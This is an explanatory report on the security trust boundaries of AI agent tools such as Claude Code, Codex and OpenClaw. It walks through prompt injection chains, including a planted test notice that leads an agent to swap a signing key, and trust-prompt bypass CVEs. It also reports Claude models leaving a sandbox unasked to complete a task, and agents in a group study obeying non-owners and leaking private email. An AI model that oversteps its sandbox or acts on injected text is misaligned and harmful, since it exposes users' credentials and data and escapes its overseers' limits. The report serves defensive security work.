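# Security trust boundaries of AI agent tools that hold credentials and execute code

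## What are these tools, and what can they reach?

An AI agent tool is a program that lets a language model read files, run commands, browse the web or call online services for a user. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot do this mainly for programmers. OpenClaw is a more general personal assistant that takes instructions through chat messages. A chatbot's user can decide not to act on a bad answer, but an agent tool takes actions itself. It normally runs under the user's account on the user's computer, with access to whatever files, keys and logins that account can open. It also reads a lot of text that the user did not write and may never look at, such as documentation, bug reports, web pages and the output of other people's programs. The security of these tools therefore depends on how they separate the user, the model, the project, the machine and the outside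 services, which deserve different degrees of trust.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself turns text into more text and cannot open a file or start a program. The harness, which is the software around the model, does those things. The two often run in different places. In Codex, the model runs in the cloud and the harness runs on the developer's laptop, according to Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes Claude Code as a harness that supplies the model with tools and manages what the model receives.

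The agent works in a loop. The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive at that point. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), Codex fills the context before the user's request with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on the permissions in force, further instructions collected from several sources, and the current folder. Some of the tools may come from MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data to an agent through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Each item in the context has a role that indicates how much weight it should have. From highest to lowest priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant.

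The model then either writes a final message to the user or requests a tool call, which is one action such as running a command or changing a file. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the end of the context and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model stops requesting actions, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of them. Everything stays in the context unless it grows too long and the harness replaces it with a shorter version. A sentence from a file that the agent opened at the start of a job can therefore still be part of the model's input many actions later.

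Anthropic lists six steps a model might take when asked to "fix the failing tests": run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The model chooses each step based on the last result instead of following a preprogrammed sequence, so whatever the tests print partly determines what it does next.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) gives a compact notation for the cycle. Given a context *ctx*, the model emits a proposal (*t*, **a**), where *t* is a tool and **a** its arguments. The harness executes the proposal and obtains an observation *o*. The new context is *ctx* · *o*, the old one with the observation appended. The paper sorts tools by effect into read, write and exec. Exec, which runs a shell command, is by far the broadest, because a command can itself read files, write files and contact other machines.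 In this scheme only the harness produces effects, so a check that must hold even when the model's judgement fails has to be in the harness or further out, in the operating system.

### What the user's account can open

Operating systems mostly hand out access by account. A program that the user starts can do what the user can do, and an agent tool is no exception: Codex, in Wiesen's words, "runs with the permissions of a real user by default". Anthropic likewise tells users that Claude can do anything they could do from the command line. A developer's account usually has a good many credentials lying within reach, that is, secrets that prove identity or grant access:

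- The model API key or login token, with which the harness identifies itself to the model's provider and runs up the bill.
- A Git or GitHub token, which lets its holder push code and open pull requests in every repository the token covers. (A repository is a project's shared store of files and their history.)
- Cloud keys, which may control servers, databases and backups.
- SSH keys, small files that log the user in to other machines.
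- Browser sessions. After a login, a website gives the browser a cookie and treats whoever presents it as the logged-in user. An agent that drives the user's browser works inside those sessions without ever needing to see the cookie.

Some credentials are stored in the user's home folder, and some are in environment variables, which are named values that a program passes to every program it starts. Others are in the project folder. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a system that gives each agent job its own small virtual machine and leaves credential files out of the copy of the project it puts there. The list of excluded files gives a fair idea of the credentials a project folder can contain: files of environment settings, private keys and certificates, saved logins for package registries and other servers, SSH keys, and a folder of Amazon cloud keys.

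Vendors limit this reach to different degrees. Codex's default mode, as Wiesen describes it, can read files almost anywhere, write only in the folder where the user started it, and use the internet only if the user turns that on. Claude Code has a sandbox for shell commands, an environment enforced from outside the model that limits what a process can touch. As of May 2026 the user had to switch it on. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* says that sandboxed commands can by default read the entire computer except for certain denied directories. It also warns that without a limit on the network, a compromised agent could send out files such as SSH keys. GitHub cautions that with automatic approval on, Copilot's command-line tool can access any file and run any command that the user can. OpenClaw's default for a single operator is to run commands on the host machine without asking, which its *Security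 trust model* calls intentional.

By default, Codex and Claude Code's sandbox restrict writing and sending data much more than reading it. In both, an agent can read far more than any one task is likely to need.

### Terms from computer security

Most of the vocabulary for discussing the security of these tools is older than language models. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* defines a trust boundary as a line between areas of a system "with different levels of trust", such as the public internet and a private network. When a request crosses that line, the system often needs to check who is making it and what they are allowed to do. It may also need to validate data that crosses the line before using it.

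Bouras and colleagues draw this line within a coding agent's context. They trust the user's request, the developer's system prompt and the user's private settings. They distrust everything that comes from the repository or from command output, including configuration files that any contributor can change. Because the model reads both kinds of text together, they also treat its tool calls as untrusted. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agent systems, Dehghantanha (2026) also treats the model's output as untrusted, but puts user input in the same category. The two differ because they assume different users. Dehghantanha's survey includes services that strangers can talk to, whereas a developer at her own keyboard already holds every permission the agent could abuse. OpenClaw can fit either case, depending on who can message it. It supports one trust boundary per gateway, the central program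 that passes messages to the agent, and everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority.

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its job requires. The classic statement of it is in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) gives an example for coding agents, which is that permission to fix a failing test should not include write access to the pipeline, the automated jobs that build and release the software.

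A program has ambient authority when its access comes from the account or environment it runs in, without anyone granting that access for the task. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that needs a shell for its legitimate work and runs where environment variables hold API keys. Every command the agent starts can read those keys, whether or not the command needs them.

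The term "confused deputy" comes from an incident in the 1970s. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a commercial time-sharing system. The operators let it write files in its home directory so that it could record usage statistics. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. That user had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, and the billing information was lost. Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code was correct when written, and became wrong when the compiler acquired the extra permission. The compiler was serving "two masters", the user and the operators, and could not specify whose authority it was using to open a given file.

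Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The injection is indirect because the candidate has no access to the system and only writes text that the system later reads.

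*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies Hardy's description to agent tools. One master is the person who installed the agent, and the other is whatever remote document or tool description the agent last retrieved. The analogy is good but slightly understates the agent's risk. Hardy's compiler could be confused only about which file to write, and a change to the system could fix that. David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable" because of how they process text, and that designers can reduce the risk but should not expect to remove it.

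### One job, followed through

Ghosh describes a typical small job: fix a failing test, upgrade a dependency, and open a pull request. A test is a short program that checks whether the code behaves as it should, a dependency is a package of outside code that the project relies on, and a pull request is a proposal to merge changes into the shared project. Suppose a developer gives this job to an agent on her laptop, in a repository that several people contribute to.

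The job needs network access to reach the model and download the new version of the package. It also needs credentials, at least a model API key and a GitHub token, and a way to return its work. The table shows the job at each boundary it crosses.

| Step | What crosses, and where | Who wrote the text or code on the far side |
|---|---|---|
| The harness loads the request and the project's instruction file | Text passes from the project into the context | The user wrote the request; any contributor may have written the file |
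| The harness calls the model, once per cycle | The context leaves the laptop, along with the model API key; a reply comes back | The model generates the reply from everything in the context |
| The agent runs the tests | Project code runs on the laptop under the user's account; its output enters the context | Contributors, and the authors of every package the tests load |
| The agent reads the bug report and the package's release notes | Text passes from the internet into the context | Anyone who can post a report; the package's maintainers |
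| The agent installs the new version | Code passes from a package registry onto the laptop | The maintainers of the package and of the packages it depends on in turn |
| The agent pushes its changes and opens the pull request | Files leave the laptop for GitHub, along with the user's token | The agent wrote the changes; reviewers and automated services write the replies |

Running the tests, the most routine step, crosses a trust boundary in two ways. The output can steer the model, and the test code can do harm directly because it runs with the user's access. Bouras and colleagues point out that permission to run pytest, a common test program for Python, is in practice permission to run whatever project code pytest loads. A developer who runs the tests by hand also risks running harmful code, but using an agent adds the risk that the model may act on what the tests print.

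Ghosh observes that everything the job requires can also be used to do damage. The connection that brings the package in can also carry data out. An agent that can read a token can send it somewhere else. The work it returns may change the project's automated workflows, which run on the next push, often on another machine with its own credentials. The pull request makes all this harder to spot because it goes out in the user's name. When Copilot opens a pull request, GitHub marks the user as its author.

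Least privilege would greatly reduce the job's access. The agent could manage with one package registry, a token for one repository, and permission to edit the source code and the list of dependencies but not the workflows. The laptop account gives it far more than that for the whole session. Even the narrower access can still be exploited. In a scenario that Bouras and colleagues use, a contributor plants a test file that prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed and the build needs the new one in a certain source file. The agent makes the edit, and the attacker, who holds the matching key, can forge logins once the change is in the project. The agent does this without opening a secret file or contacting an unfamiliar address, because the attack only requires it to edit source code, as the user asked it to do.

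## How do their trust boundaries differ from a web application's?

Some of what many programmers learned about trust boundaries from web applications misleads them about agent tools. David C reports that security professionals with web application experience often misunderstand prompt injection because they assume it works like an older kind of injection they already know how to stop. An agent on a laptop also differs from a web application in who its users are, where its code runs and whose access it uses.

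### A typical web application

An online invoicing service, for example, runs its code on servers that the operator controls. The operator trusts those servers and the database behind them, but treats anything that arrives over the internet as possibly hostile, including requests from paying customers. The main trust boundary lies between the customer's browser and the server.

A login establishes who the user is, and a session cookie identifies them on later requests. For each request, the server must decide whether that user may perform a given action on a given record, which is called authorisation. The operator must also isolate customers (or "tenants") from one another, because they share one program and often one database. If a programmer leaves out the check on who owns an invoice, a customer may be able to fetch somebody else's. This is called an insecure direct object reference (IDOR),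 and it is among the most familiar flaws in web applications.

The server can read every invoice but acts for customers who have much less access, which makes it a deputy of the kind Hardy described. Authorisation checks keep it from misusing its access. They work because programmers decided in advance which operations the server offers, and nothing a customer types should add a new one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the general arrangement, in which an untrusted system sends requests to a trusted computing base, the components that must work correctly for the whole system to be secure. The trusted computing base checks a policy before it answers.

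The table compares this with an agent tool that one developer runs on her own computer.

| | Server-side web application | Agent tool on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted party | The operator and the server's code | The user, who already controls the account |
| Usual attacker | A remote user, with or without a login | Someone who writes text or code that the agent will read or run |
| Route of attack | Requests to the server | Project files, web pages, packages, command output, messages |
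| Authority behind an action | The server's, narrowed by checks on the logged-in user | The user's own, often in full |
| Instructions and data | Separable, for example with prepared statements | Mixed in a single stream of tokens |
| Policy | Written in advance for a fixed set of operations | Depends on the task, which can change at any moment |
| Other customers | On the same system, behind isolation | Usually none |

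### Who attacks, and with whose authority

A web application must treat its users as possible attackers, but the user of a local agent already has every permission the agent has, so login and per-user authorisation matter much less. The attacker is someone other than the user and may never send the agent a request.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside. Web applications also face versions of user misuse and outside attacks. Misbehaviour by the model has no close counterpart, because the operator of a web application does not expect its own code to look for a way around a restriction. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to complete a task without anyone asking them to leave it.

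For this reason *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* puts the model outside the trusted computing base, which includes the operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the component that enforces the policy. In the invoicing service, trusted code decides how to handle a request, whereas in an agent tool the untrusted model chooses the actions from within a program that the user started and thinks of as her own. The most important boundary is therefore between the model and the software that carries out its requests, where a user has no reason to expect one.

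A web server has broad access, but for each request it narrows that access to what the logged-in customer may do. An ordinary local agent has no equivalent step. Its commands run under the user's account, and the operating system cannot distinguish a command prompted by the user's request from one prompted by a sentence in a package's release notes. According to Anthropic, when a manipulated tool result has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

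David C quotes a rule, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that would restore something like per-user authorisation: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. In the previous section's example, an agent that has read a public bug report would have only the rights of the stranger who wrote it. It might be able to post a comment, but it could not run the tests or push a fix. The rule is sound security, but it removes most of what makes a coding agent useful unless designers can separate reading untrusted text from taking actions.

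### Instructions and data

The older kind of injection David C means is SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A web application often builds a query around something a visitor typed, such as a surname. If the programmer pastes that text directly into the query, a visitor can type SQL instead of a surname, and the database will execute it.

Prepared statements, also called parameterised queries, prevent this. The program gives the database the query with a placeholder for the surname. The database works out the structure of the query, and the program supplies the surname separately, as a value. The database cannot interpret the surname as part of the instruction, whatever the visitor typed. Programmers were slow to adopt such methods. According to David C, SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010, and became rare on websites only after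 a decade of breaches.

A language model has no equivalent of the placeholder in a SQL prepared statement, which guarantees that the database won't run data as a command. The model receives its whole context as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can mark some passages as data, or train the model to give more weight to others. These measures make attacks harder but don't guarantee that they fail, because the marks are part of the same sequence and the model may still act on a sentence inside them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures, without proof, that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to keep instructions and data apart.

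Even if someone found a way to separate instructions from data, an agent tool would still have a problem that a database does not. A database never needs to treat a stored value, such as a surname, as a command, but an agent tool often should follow instructions it finds while working. For example, it may learn how to run the tests from the project's instruction file, and it learns how to call an MCP tool from that tool's description.

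*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares agents that receive new instructions while running to web pages that load additional scripts while running. A website's owner chooses which scripts to include, the scripts usually come from explicit addresses, and the browser can restrict what they do. An agent usually has no reliable record of where a sentence came from, and restricting that sentence's influence on the model is at best probabilistic. Users also often give an agent incomplete instructions and expect it to find out the rest, so they cannot list the legitimate sources in advance as a website's owner can.

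### A policy that changes with the task

Security policies normally govern programs that do a fixed set of things. For example, a customer of an invoicing service may view and pay her own invoices, and this will still be true next month. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the similar example of Android apps. The makers of the operating system define a set of permissions, the app's developer selects the ones the app needs, and the user decides whether to grant them. This works because a typical app has one purpose, which its developer knows.

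An agent tool has no developer in that position, because the user makes up the task as she goes along. In the job from the previous section, only the upgrade needs the package registry and only the pull request needs the GitHub token. If the agent holds both permissions from the start, it has more access than it needs most of the time. If the policy changes with the task, something has to translate "now open a pull request" into precise permissions, and a model doing this may make mistakes. The paper calls for formal verification of such policies, meaning mathematical proof that they enforce the intended limits. It treats whether a policy captures what the user meant as an open research problem.

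### OpenClaw's trust model

OpenClaw's documentation describes a trust model for this kind of program in unusual detail. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that the project had more than 360,000 GitHub stars, a rough measure of interest, by May 2026.

OpenClaw supports one trust boundary per gateway, which can contain a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. An authenticated operator has a trusted role across the whole gateway, and OpenClaw also treats anyone who can change the gateway's configuration on the host machine as an operator. A team can give its members named roles with different powers, but the documentation calls these "collaboration guardrails, not tenant isolation". People who might attack each other need separate gateways, preferably under separate accounts or on separate machines.

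A web application's session cookie both selects the user's session and proves her right to it, whereas OpenClaw's session key only tells the gateway which conversation to load and does not authorise access. By default, an agent that can use tools and runs outside a sandbox can list, read and search the sessions of every agent on the gateway, including other users' transcripts, and can send messages to them. The same access would be a serious breach in an invoicing service. OpenClaw's operator can narrow it in the settings.

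OpenClaw publishes a list of findings that it closes without action, several of which would be ordinary vulnerabilities in a web application. In the table, a node is a device paired with the gateway, on which the gateway can run commands.

| Reported finding | Why OpenClaw closes it |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection with no bypass of a policy, authentication or sandbox | Guardrails on content reduce the risk of abuse but are not a boundary |
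| One user can attack another on a shared gateway | OpenClaw does not support hostile users on one gateway |
| An operator can read other sessions' chat history (reported as IDOR) | Operators have trusted access to the whole gateway |
| The session key does not check who the user is | The key only routes a message to a conversation |
| Agents can see and message one another's sessions by default | They are inside the same trust boundary |
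| The gateway does not tell browsers to insist on encryption (HSTS) | In the deployment concerned, only programs on the same machine can connect |
| Incoming Discord notifications lack signature checks | The code has no such incoming route |
| Pairing details do not limit each command on a node | The gateway's command policy and the node's own approvals set those limits |
| The gateway can approve new nodes by network address | The feature is off by default, the operator must list the addresses, and it covers only a first pairing that requests no special permissions |
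| The gateway approves some nodes over SSH by default | The node's key must exactly match one already in the operator's account on a machine the operator controls |

Much of the list follows from the premise that everyone on a gateway trusts everyone else, so one user reading another's chat is not a breach. Other entries depend on facts about the code, such as a route that does not exist or a key that must match. The entry on prompt injection needs a different justification, because the injected text can come from someone well outside the trust boundary. OpenClaw does not deny that such text can cause harm. It advises designers to assume that people can manipulate the model, and to limit the damage by deciding first who can talk to the agent and then where it can act. Whether the vendor should also count a successful injection as its own vulnerability is disputed.

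Putting identity first makes security depend heavily on the code that receives messages, and that code has the usual problems of a web application. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 35 security advisories about OpenClaw's connections to messaging services, across 15 platforms. In 13 of them, an outsider could get past the list of permitted senders because OpenClaw identified people by something they could change on the platform, such as a display name. Ten concerned faulty checks on whether an incoming notification came from the stated service. The other 12 involved leaked credentials or injected content. OpenClaw can reasonably omit authorisation between people inside the gateway only if authentication at the edge works.

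### The same model on a server and on a laptop

Anthropic's products show that the trust boundaries depend more on where the code runs than on the model. When Claude runs code in claude.ai, the company's chat service, the code runs on Anthropic's servers, not on the user's computer. It runs in a container, which is an isolated environment for running programs. The container uses gVisor, software that intercepts a program's requests to the operating system's core and handles them itself. The container's files last for one session.

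Anthropic says that this gives claude.ai "a more traditional threat model", in which the company protects its own infrastructure and keeps tenants safe from one another. Most of the security work before the launch therefore involved configuring networks, authenticating internal services to each other and managing the containers, which are familiar tasks for operators of large web services. Reviewers concentrated on the parts that Anthropic had built itself, since gVisor had already withstood years of attention from capable attackers.

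If something goes wrong in claude.ai's container, the first things at risk are the container and whatever Anthropic has failed to isolate from it. If something goes wrong in Claude Code, on the user's own machine, her files are at risk, and there may be no other customer nearby to protect. Anthropic also relied on Claude Code's users to supply part of the security. It launched the tool with free access to read files and a permission prompt for anything that wrote files, ran commands or used the network, on the grounds that developers can judge what a command does. The claude.ai container asks for no such judgement. (Anthropic's Cowork, which is for office work, runs code on the user's computer but inside a virtual machine.)

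The server-side container has no lasting workspace and cannot reach the user's files, so it is of little use for working on a large project on a developer's laptop. It also does not remove prompt injection, because Claude.ai can call connectors, which link it to outside services, and text from those services enters the model's context. The container limits what stray code can access, but not what the model can do through a service the user has connected.

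### Agents that several people share

The assumption that an agent has one trusted user fails once the agent joins a group chat. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested this with six OpenClaw agents that ran on isolated virtual machines and were connected to email and the chat service Discord. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and controlled its permissions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave. Two agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus, and the other four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model.

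The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, as long as the request did not look harmful. They ran commands, moved files and gave out information from email. One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, mostly unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. Another refused a direct request for a social security number in an email, but disclosed the number when asked for the email itself. The agents refused some other requests, such as those for their own configuration files.

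Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and did not try to estimate how often it occurs. They also gave the agents an unrestricted shell and placed no limits on their tools, so the model's judgement was often the only barrier to a non-owner. Still, OpenClaw's documentation would lead one to expect this outcome, since everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority, including people the owner may think of as guests.

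Agents that pass requests to one another can also accept false claims of authority. In *GreyZone* (2026), which tested a team's shared agent linked to a private one, the shared agent at first protected a confidential memo but then accepted the requester's own claim to be authorised. A web application can attach a verified identity to each request and check it again at every service the request reaches. Agents that exchange messages in ordinary prose need the same identity and checks, with the identity in a form that the model cannot rewrite.

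### Agents on a provider's servers

A hosted agent tool can have many tenants, as a web application does, but each tenant may also be able to run code. OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* describes giving every tenant a "cell", which is a complete gateway in its own container with separate files, credentials and messaging accounts. A conventional web application serves all its customers from one program and relies on that program to check access to every record. OpenClaw leaves its program unchanged and relies on the containers to isolate tenants.

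The tenants still have to trust whoever runs the host machine, because an administrator can read their data and enter their containers. OpenClaw recommends stronger isolation, such as gVisor or small virtual machines, for riskier workloads, and separate machines for tenants who are hostile or do not trust the same operator. The feature that manages the cells is still experimental, and it does not restrict where a cell may send data unless the operator adds a rule.

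Ordinary cloud hosting may be too weak to contain these tools. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes two tests that Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research carried out in 2025 on commercial agent products. The first product helped developers resolve issues on GitHub. Once a repository owner had asked the assistant to look at an issue, the person who opened it could run code on the hosting platform, even with no other permissions. The container there could reach storage that held copies of other repositories. The second product let customers build and publish their own chatbots. Its containers did not restrict outgoing connections, and data from one session could survive into another, where a different user might find it.

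A hosted agent's trust boundaries are in the same places as a web application's, but they have to withstand more. The developers of the GitHub assistant had assumed that their cloud infrastructure was secure enough because it had hosted other applications. Eykholt and colleagues explain that this did not follow, because a traditional application offers functions that its programmers defined, whereas an agent writes and runs new code in response to outside input. An attacker has to find a flaw in a traditional application before running code on the server, but an agent runs code there as part of its normal function, so the container has to hold against that code from the start.

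Some products have both kinds of boundary. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent that runs on developers' machines, and its maker also offers a hosted service through which teams share access to AI models. In October 2026 OpenCode confirmed a breach of the hosted service that exposed API keys its users had stored there. Days later a security company disclosed an unrelated flaw in the local tool that let a malicious MCP server run code on a developer's Windows machine during login. OpenCode's maker had already fixed it in September, in version 1.18.33. The researcher who found the flaw contrasted the two as "Different target and attacker position" (Poireault, 2026, *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw*). A customer of both products needs the provider to protect its server and the tool to protect her laptop from the servers it connects to.

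### Listeners on the user's machine

Even a purely local agent often contains a small web server, so that a code editor or control panel on the same computer can connect to it. The server usually listens on "localhost", an address reachable only from that computer. A web page can still reach it through the user's browser, which runs code from every site the user visits. Developers have often overlooked this and assumed that only the user's own programs can connect. Browsers limit what a page can do to other addresses, but not enough to protect a server that accepts every request.

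*CVE-2026-22812 Detail* (NVD, 2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in OpenCode. The tool automatically started a local web server that required no authentication and had permissive rules on requests from other sites. Any program on the computer, or any website the user opened, could therefore run commands with the user's privileges. Version 1.0.216 fixed the flaw.

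Claude Code's extensions for code editors had a similar weakness. NVD's *CVE-2025-52882 Detail* attributes it to a missing check on where a connection came from and rates its severity 8.8 out of 10. In VS Code and editors derived from it, a malicious web page could read files on the user's computer. Anthropic released a patch on 13 June 2025.

OpenClaw has also had to fix a flaw of this sort. According to GitLab's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), gateways that used a password did not adequately check connections from web pages or limit repeated guesses, so a malicious page that the user opened might have guessed the password. Version 2026.2.25 fixed this, and the advisory rates the severity at 4.7 because the attack depended on a successful guess. OpenClaw treated this flaw as a vulnerability but dismissed the missing encryption setting on a local gateway. The two decisions are consistent because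 the password protects the one boundary that OpenClaw promises to maintain, and this flaw could have let a stranger cross it.

An agent that browses can create the same exposure. Microsoft (2026) found that untrusted web content could reach a local service through an agent in AutoGen Studio, a tool for building prototype agents. Anthropic advises developers to treat connections to a localhost listener like requests from the internet. The web application's rules therefore apply to this part of a local agent. The listener needs to authenticate its callers and check which site a request comes from, even if it only accepts connections from the same machine.

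## What does a user trust by opening a project or adding a plugin?

Opening a stranger's project in an agent tool can be almost as risky as running a stranger's code, even though it seems to involve only looking at files. Some project files configure the harness and can make it start programs or change where it sends data, sometimes before the user types anything. This does not require the model to read the files or be tricked by their contents. Plugins bring in the same kind of content from outside the project, and many update themselves after installation.

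### Settings that start programs

Claude Code reads some of its settings from a file inside the project. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point found three kinds of setting in that file with effects well beyond the project folder.

Hooks are commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session or the end of a file edit. Because hooks run whether or not the model calls for them, teams use them to format code or block changes to important files. MCP configuration lists the servers a project uses and the command that starts each one, so connecting to a local server means running a program. The settings file can set environment variables, including one that determines the address where Claude Code sends its model requests.

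Keeping such settings in the project gives a developer who clones the repository (copies it to her own machine) the same tools and formatting rules as her colleagues, without any setup. But anyone who can commit changes to the repository can also change the settings. Donenfeld and Vanunu describe three ways a harmful file could arrive: in a pull request whose other changes look legitimate, in a useful-looking public project that an attacker sets up as bait, or through a colleague's compromised account. Reviewers may well miss it, because developers tend to see configuration as a description of the project and check it less closely than code.

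Claude Code was not the only tool with this weakness. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Codex's command-line tool ran commands from a project's MCP configuration at startup without asking the user. That flaw is CVE-2025-61260. (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of known flaws.)

### Open, ask, parse, run

A trust prompt protects the user only if it appears before the tool parses the project's configuration. A safe tool opens the folder without acting on anything in it, then asks whether the user trusts the project. If the user does, the tool parses the configuration and then runs whatever it calls for. If the tool parses the settings before asking, they may change how it behaves while the prompt is still on the screen.

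CVE-2025-59536 was a failure of this kind. Claude Code normally asked the user before starting MCP servers listed by a project. But the project's own settings file could turn on automatic approval, so whoever wrote the file could approve the servers for the user. When Donenfeld and Vanunu tried this with a harmless program, its window opened on top of the trust prompt before they had answered it. An attacker could have run any command with the user's access.

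Through CVE-2026-21852, a project setting could redirect Claude Code's requests from Anthropic's servers to an address the attacker chose, without running a command. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*, Claude Code read the setting and began sending requests before it showed the trust prompt. The requests included the user's API key.

Donenfeld and Vanunu had reported another flaw involving hooks before either of these. After they accepted the trust prompt, a hook from the project ran without further confirmation. The prompt had said that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", so they expected a separate request for each command.

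The dates in the table are from Donenfeld and Vanunu's timeline, and the version numbers and severity scores are from The Hacker News.

| | Hooks flaw (no CVE number) | CVE-2025-59536 | CVE-2026-21852 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to Anthropic | 21 July 2025 | 3 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Fixed | 26 August 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 28 December 2025 |
| Advisory published | 29 August 2025 | 3 October 2025 | 21 January 2026 |
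| First fixed version | 1.0.87 | 1.0.111 | 2.0.65 |
| Severity out of 10 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| Effect | Project commands ran without separate approval | Project commands ran before the user answered the trust prompt | The user's API key could go to an attacker's server |
| Fix | A clearer warning in the trust prompt | No MCP server starts before the user approves it, whatever the project's settings | No request leaves the machine before the user accepts the trust prompt |

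INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), an entry in the catalogue of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also gives that flaw a score of 8.8 on the older version of the scale. The score for CVE-2026-21852 is much lower, but Donenfeld and Vanunu argue that its effects could spread further. An attacker who runs code compromises one developer's machine, whereas one who steals a key may gain access to files a whole team has stored with Anthropic and can run up charges on the account. This comparison understates the effects of the first two flaws a little, since code that runs under the developer's account can often find the API key as well.

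Anthropic says it received three reports between mid-2025 and January 2026 of flaws that let code execute before the user had consented to anything. It traces all three to Claude Code parsing input from a folder that the user did not yet trust. Each fix delayed parsing and running a project's configuration until the user accepts the trust prompt. Anthropic's advice to trust localhost listeners no more than a request from the internet also covers opening a project and loading its configuration.

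Anthropic says the hook ran before the trust prompt, but Donenfeld and Vanunu of Check Point saw it run after they had accepted the prompt. Their version fits the fix better, because the fix was a clearer warning, which wouldn't stop a hook that had already run. If they are right, the hook in that case correctly ran only after the user accepted, but the prompt didn't make clear what she was agreeing to.

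### Other programs that read the folder

Even if a harness doesn't load its own configuration from a project before the user trusts the folder, it can still run the project's code too early by starting another program there. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes a case with Yarn, a tool that installs JavaScript packages. Claude Code started Yarn to check its version, and Yarn loaded the project's Yarn configuration, which could run code before the user had answered the trust prompt. Anthropic had released a fix by the time the advisory appeared in November 2025.

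A repository's settings for Git, the program that records a project's history, can also name a helper program for Git to run. Agent tools can trigger that helper when they call Git in the background to find out which files have changed. *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Manifold Security disclosed eight such flaws in seven command-line agents in September 2026. The helper ran with the user's privileges, outside the agent's sandbox and without a permission prompt. In Claude Code, it could run before the user accepted the trust prompt.

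An ordinary clone does not copy these settings, so the attack works only if the victim receives the project in some other way, such as in an archive or from a shared drive. Fixes shipped in version 0.131.0 of Codex's command-line tool and version 1.44.0 of the open-source agent goose. Cursor has also released a fix.

Anthropic has fixed this startup problem in Claude Code twice. Version 2.0.34, from November 2025, no longer called Git before the trust prompt, but Manifold found the early call again in version 2.1.193, from June 2026. Anthropic had removed it by version 2.1.196. Two conventional code editors, Visual Studio Code and the JetBrains family, needed fixes for similar trust prompt bypasses several years earlier. Any later change to the startup code can bring the problem back, so a single fix is weak protection unless the maker also checks, for each new version, that nothing from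 the folder runs before the user has answered the prompt.

### After the user says yes

The user accepts the trust prompt for a folder once, but the folder's contents keep changing as colleagues commit new files and the agent edits files as it works. If text written by a stranger has influenced the model, the agent may write harmful settings into a project that was clean when the user accepted it.

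In December 2025, the security researcher Ari Marzouk published a study of this problem called IDEsaster. An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with built-in tools for running and testing programs. Over six months, Marzouk found more than 30 flaws in AI-assisted editors and plug-in assistants, and 24 of the flaws received CVE numbers. According to The Hacker News, the affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. Every AI editor Marzouk tested was vulnerable to several of the same attacks.

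In these attacks, injected text first gives the model the attacker's goal. The agent then takes an action that doesn't need the user's approval, typically writing a file inside the project. Finally, an ordinary editor feature reacts to that file. In one group of flaws, the editor automatically fetched an outside resource that the new file referred to, and the request carried private data to the attacker. In another, the agent changed the editor's settings so that the editor started a program the attacker had chosen.

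Earlier attacks mostly made an agent change its own configuration or misuse its own tools. In IDEsaster, the harm comes from features of the underlying editor that were reasonably safe when only a person could operate them. Marzouk argues that makers of AI editors "effectively ignore the base software" in their threat models because those features caused no trouble for years.

The Yarn and Git flaws support this argument and extend it from the editor to the other programs that an agent tool calls. The total of 30 is less informative, because several CVE numbers refer to the same attack in different products, and there were far fewer than 30 distinct attacks. But that repetition is the best evidence for Marzouk's point, since unrelated programming errors would not have appeared in every product tested.

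Part of the problem was that products commonly let the agent write files inside the project without approval by default, because their makers assumed these edits would affect only the project. But a project can also contain settings files, and changing one can affect the whole machine. Makers can treat those few files differently from source code, though they first have to identify every file that can change how the editor behaves.

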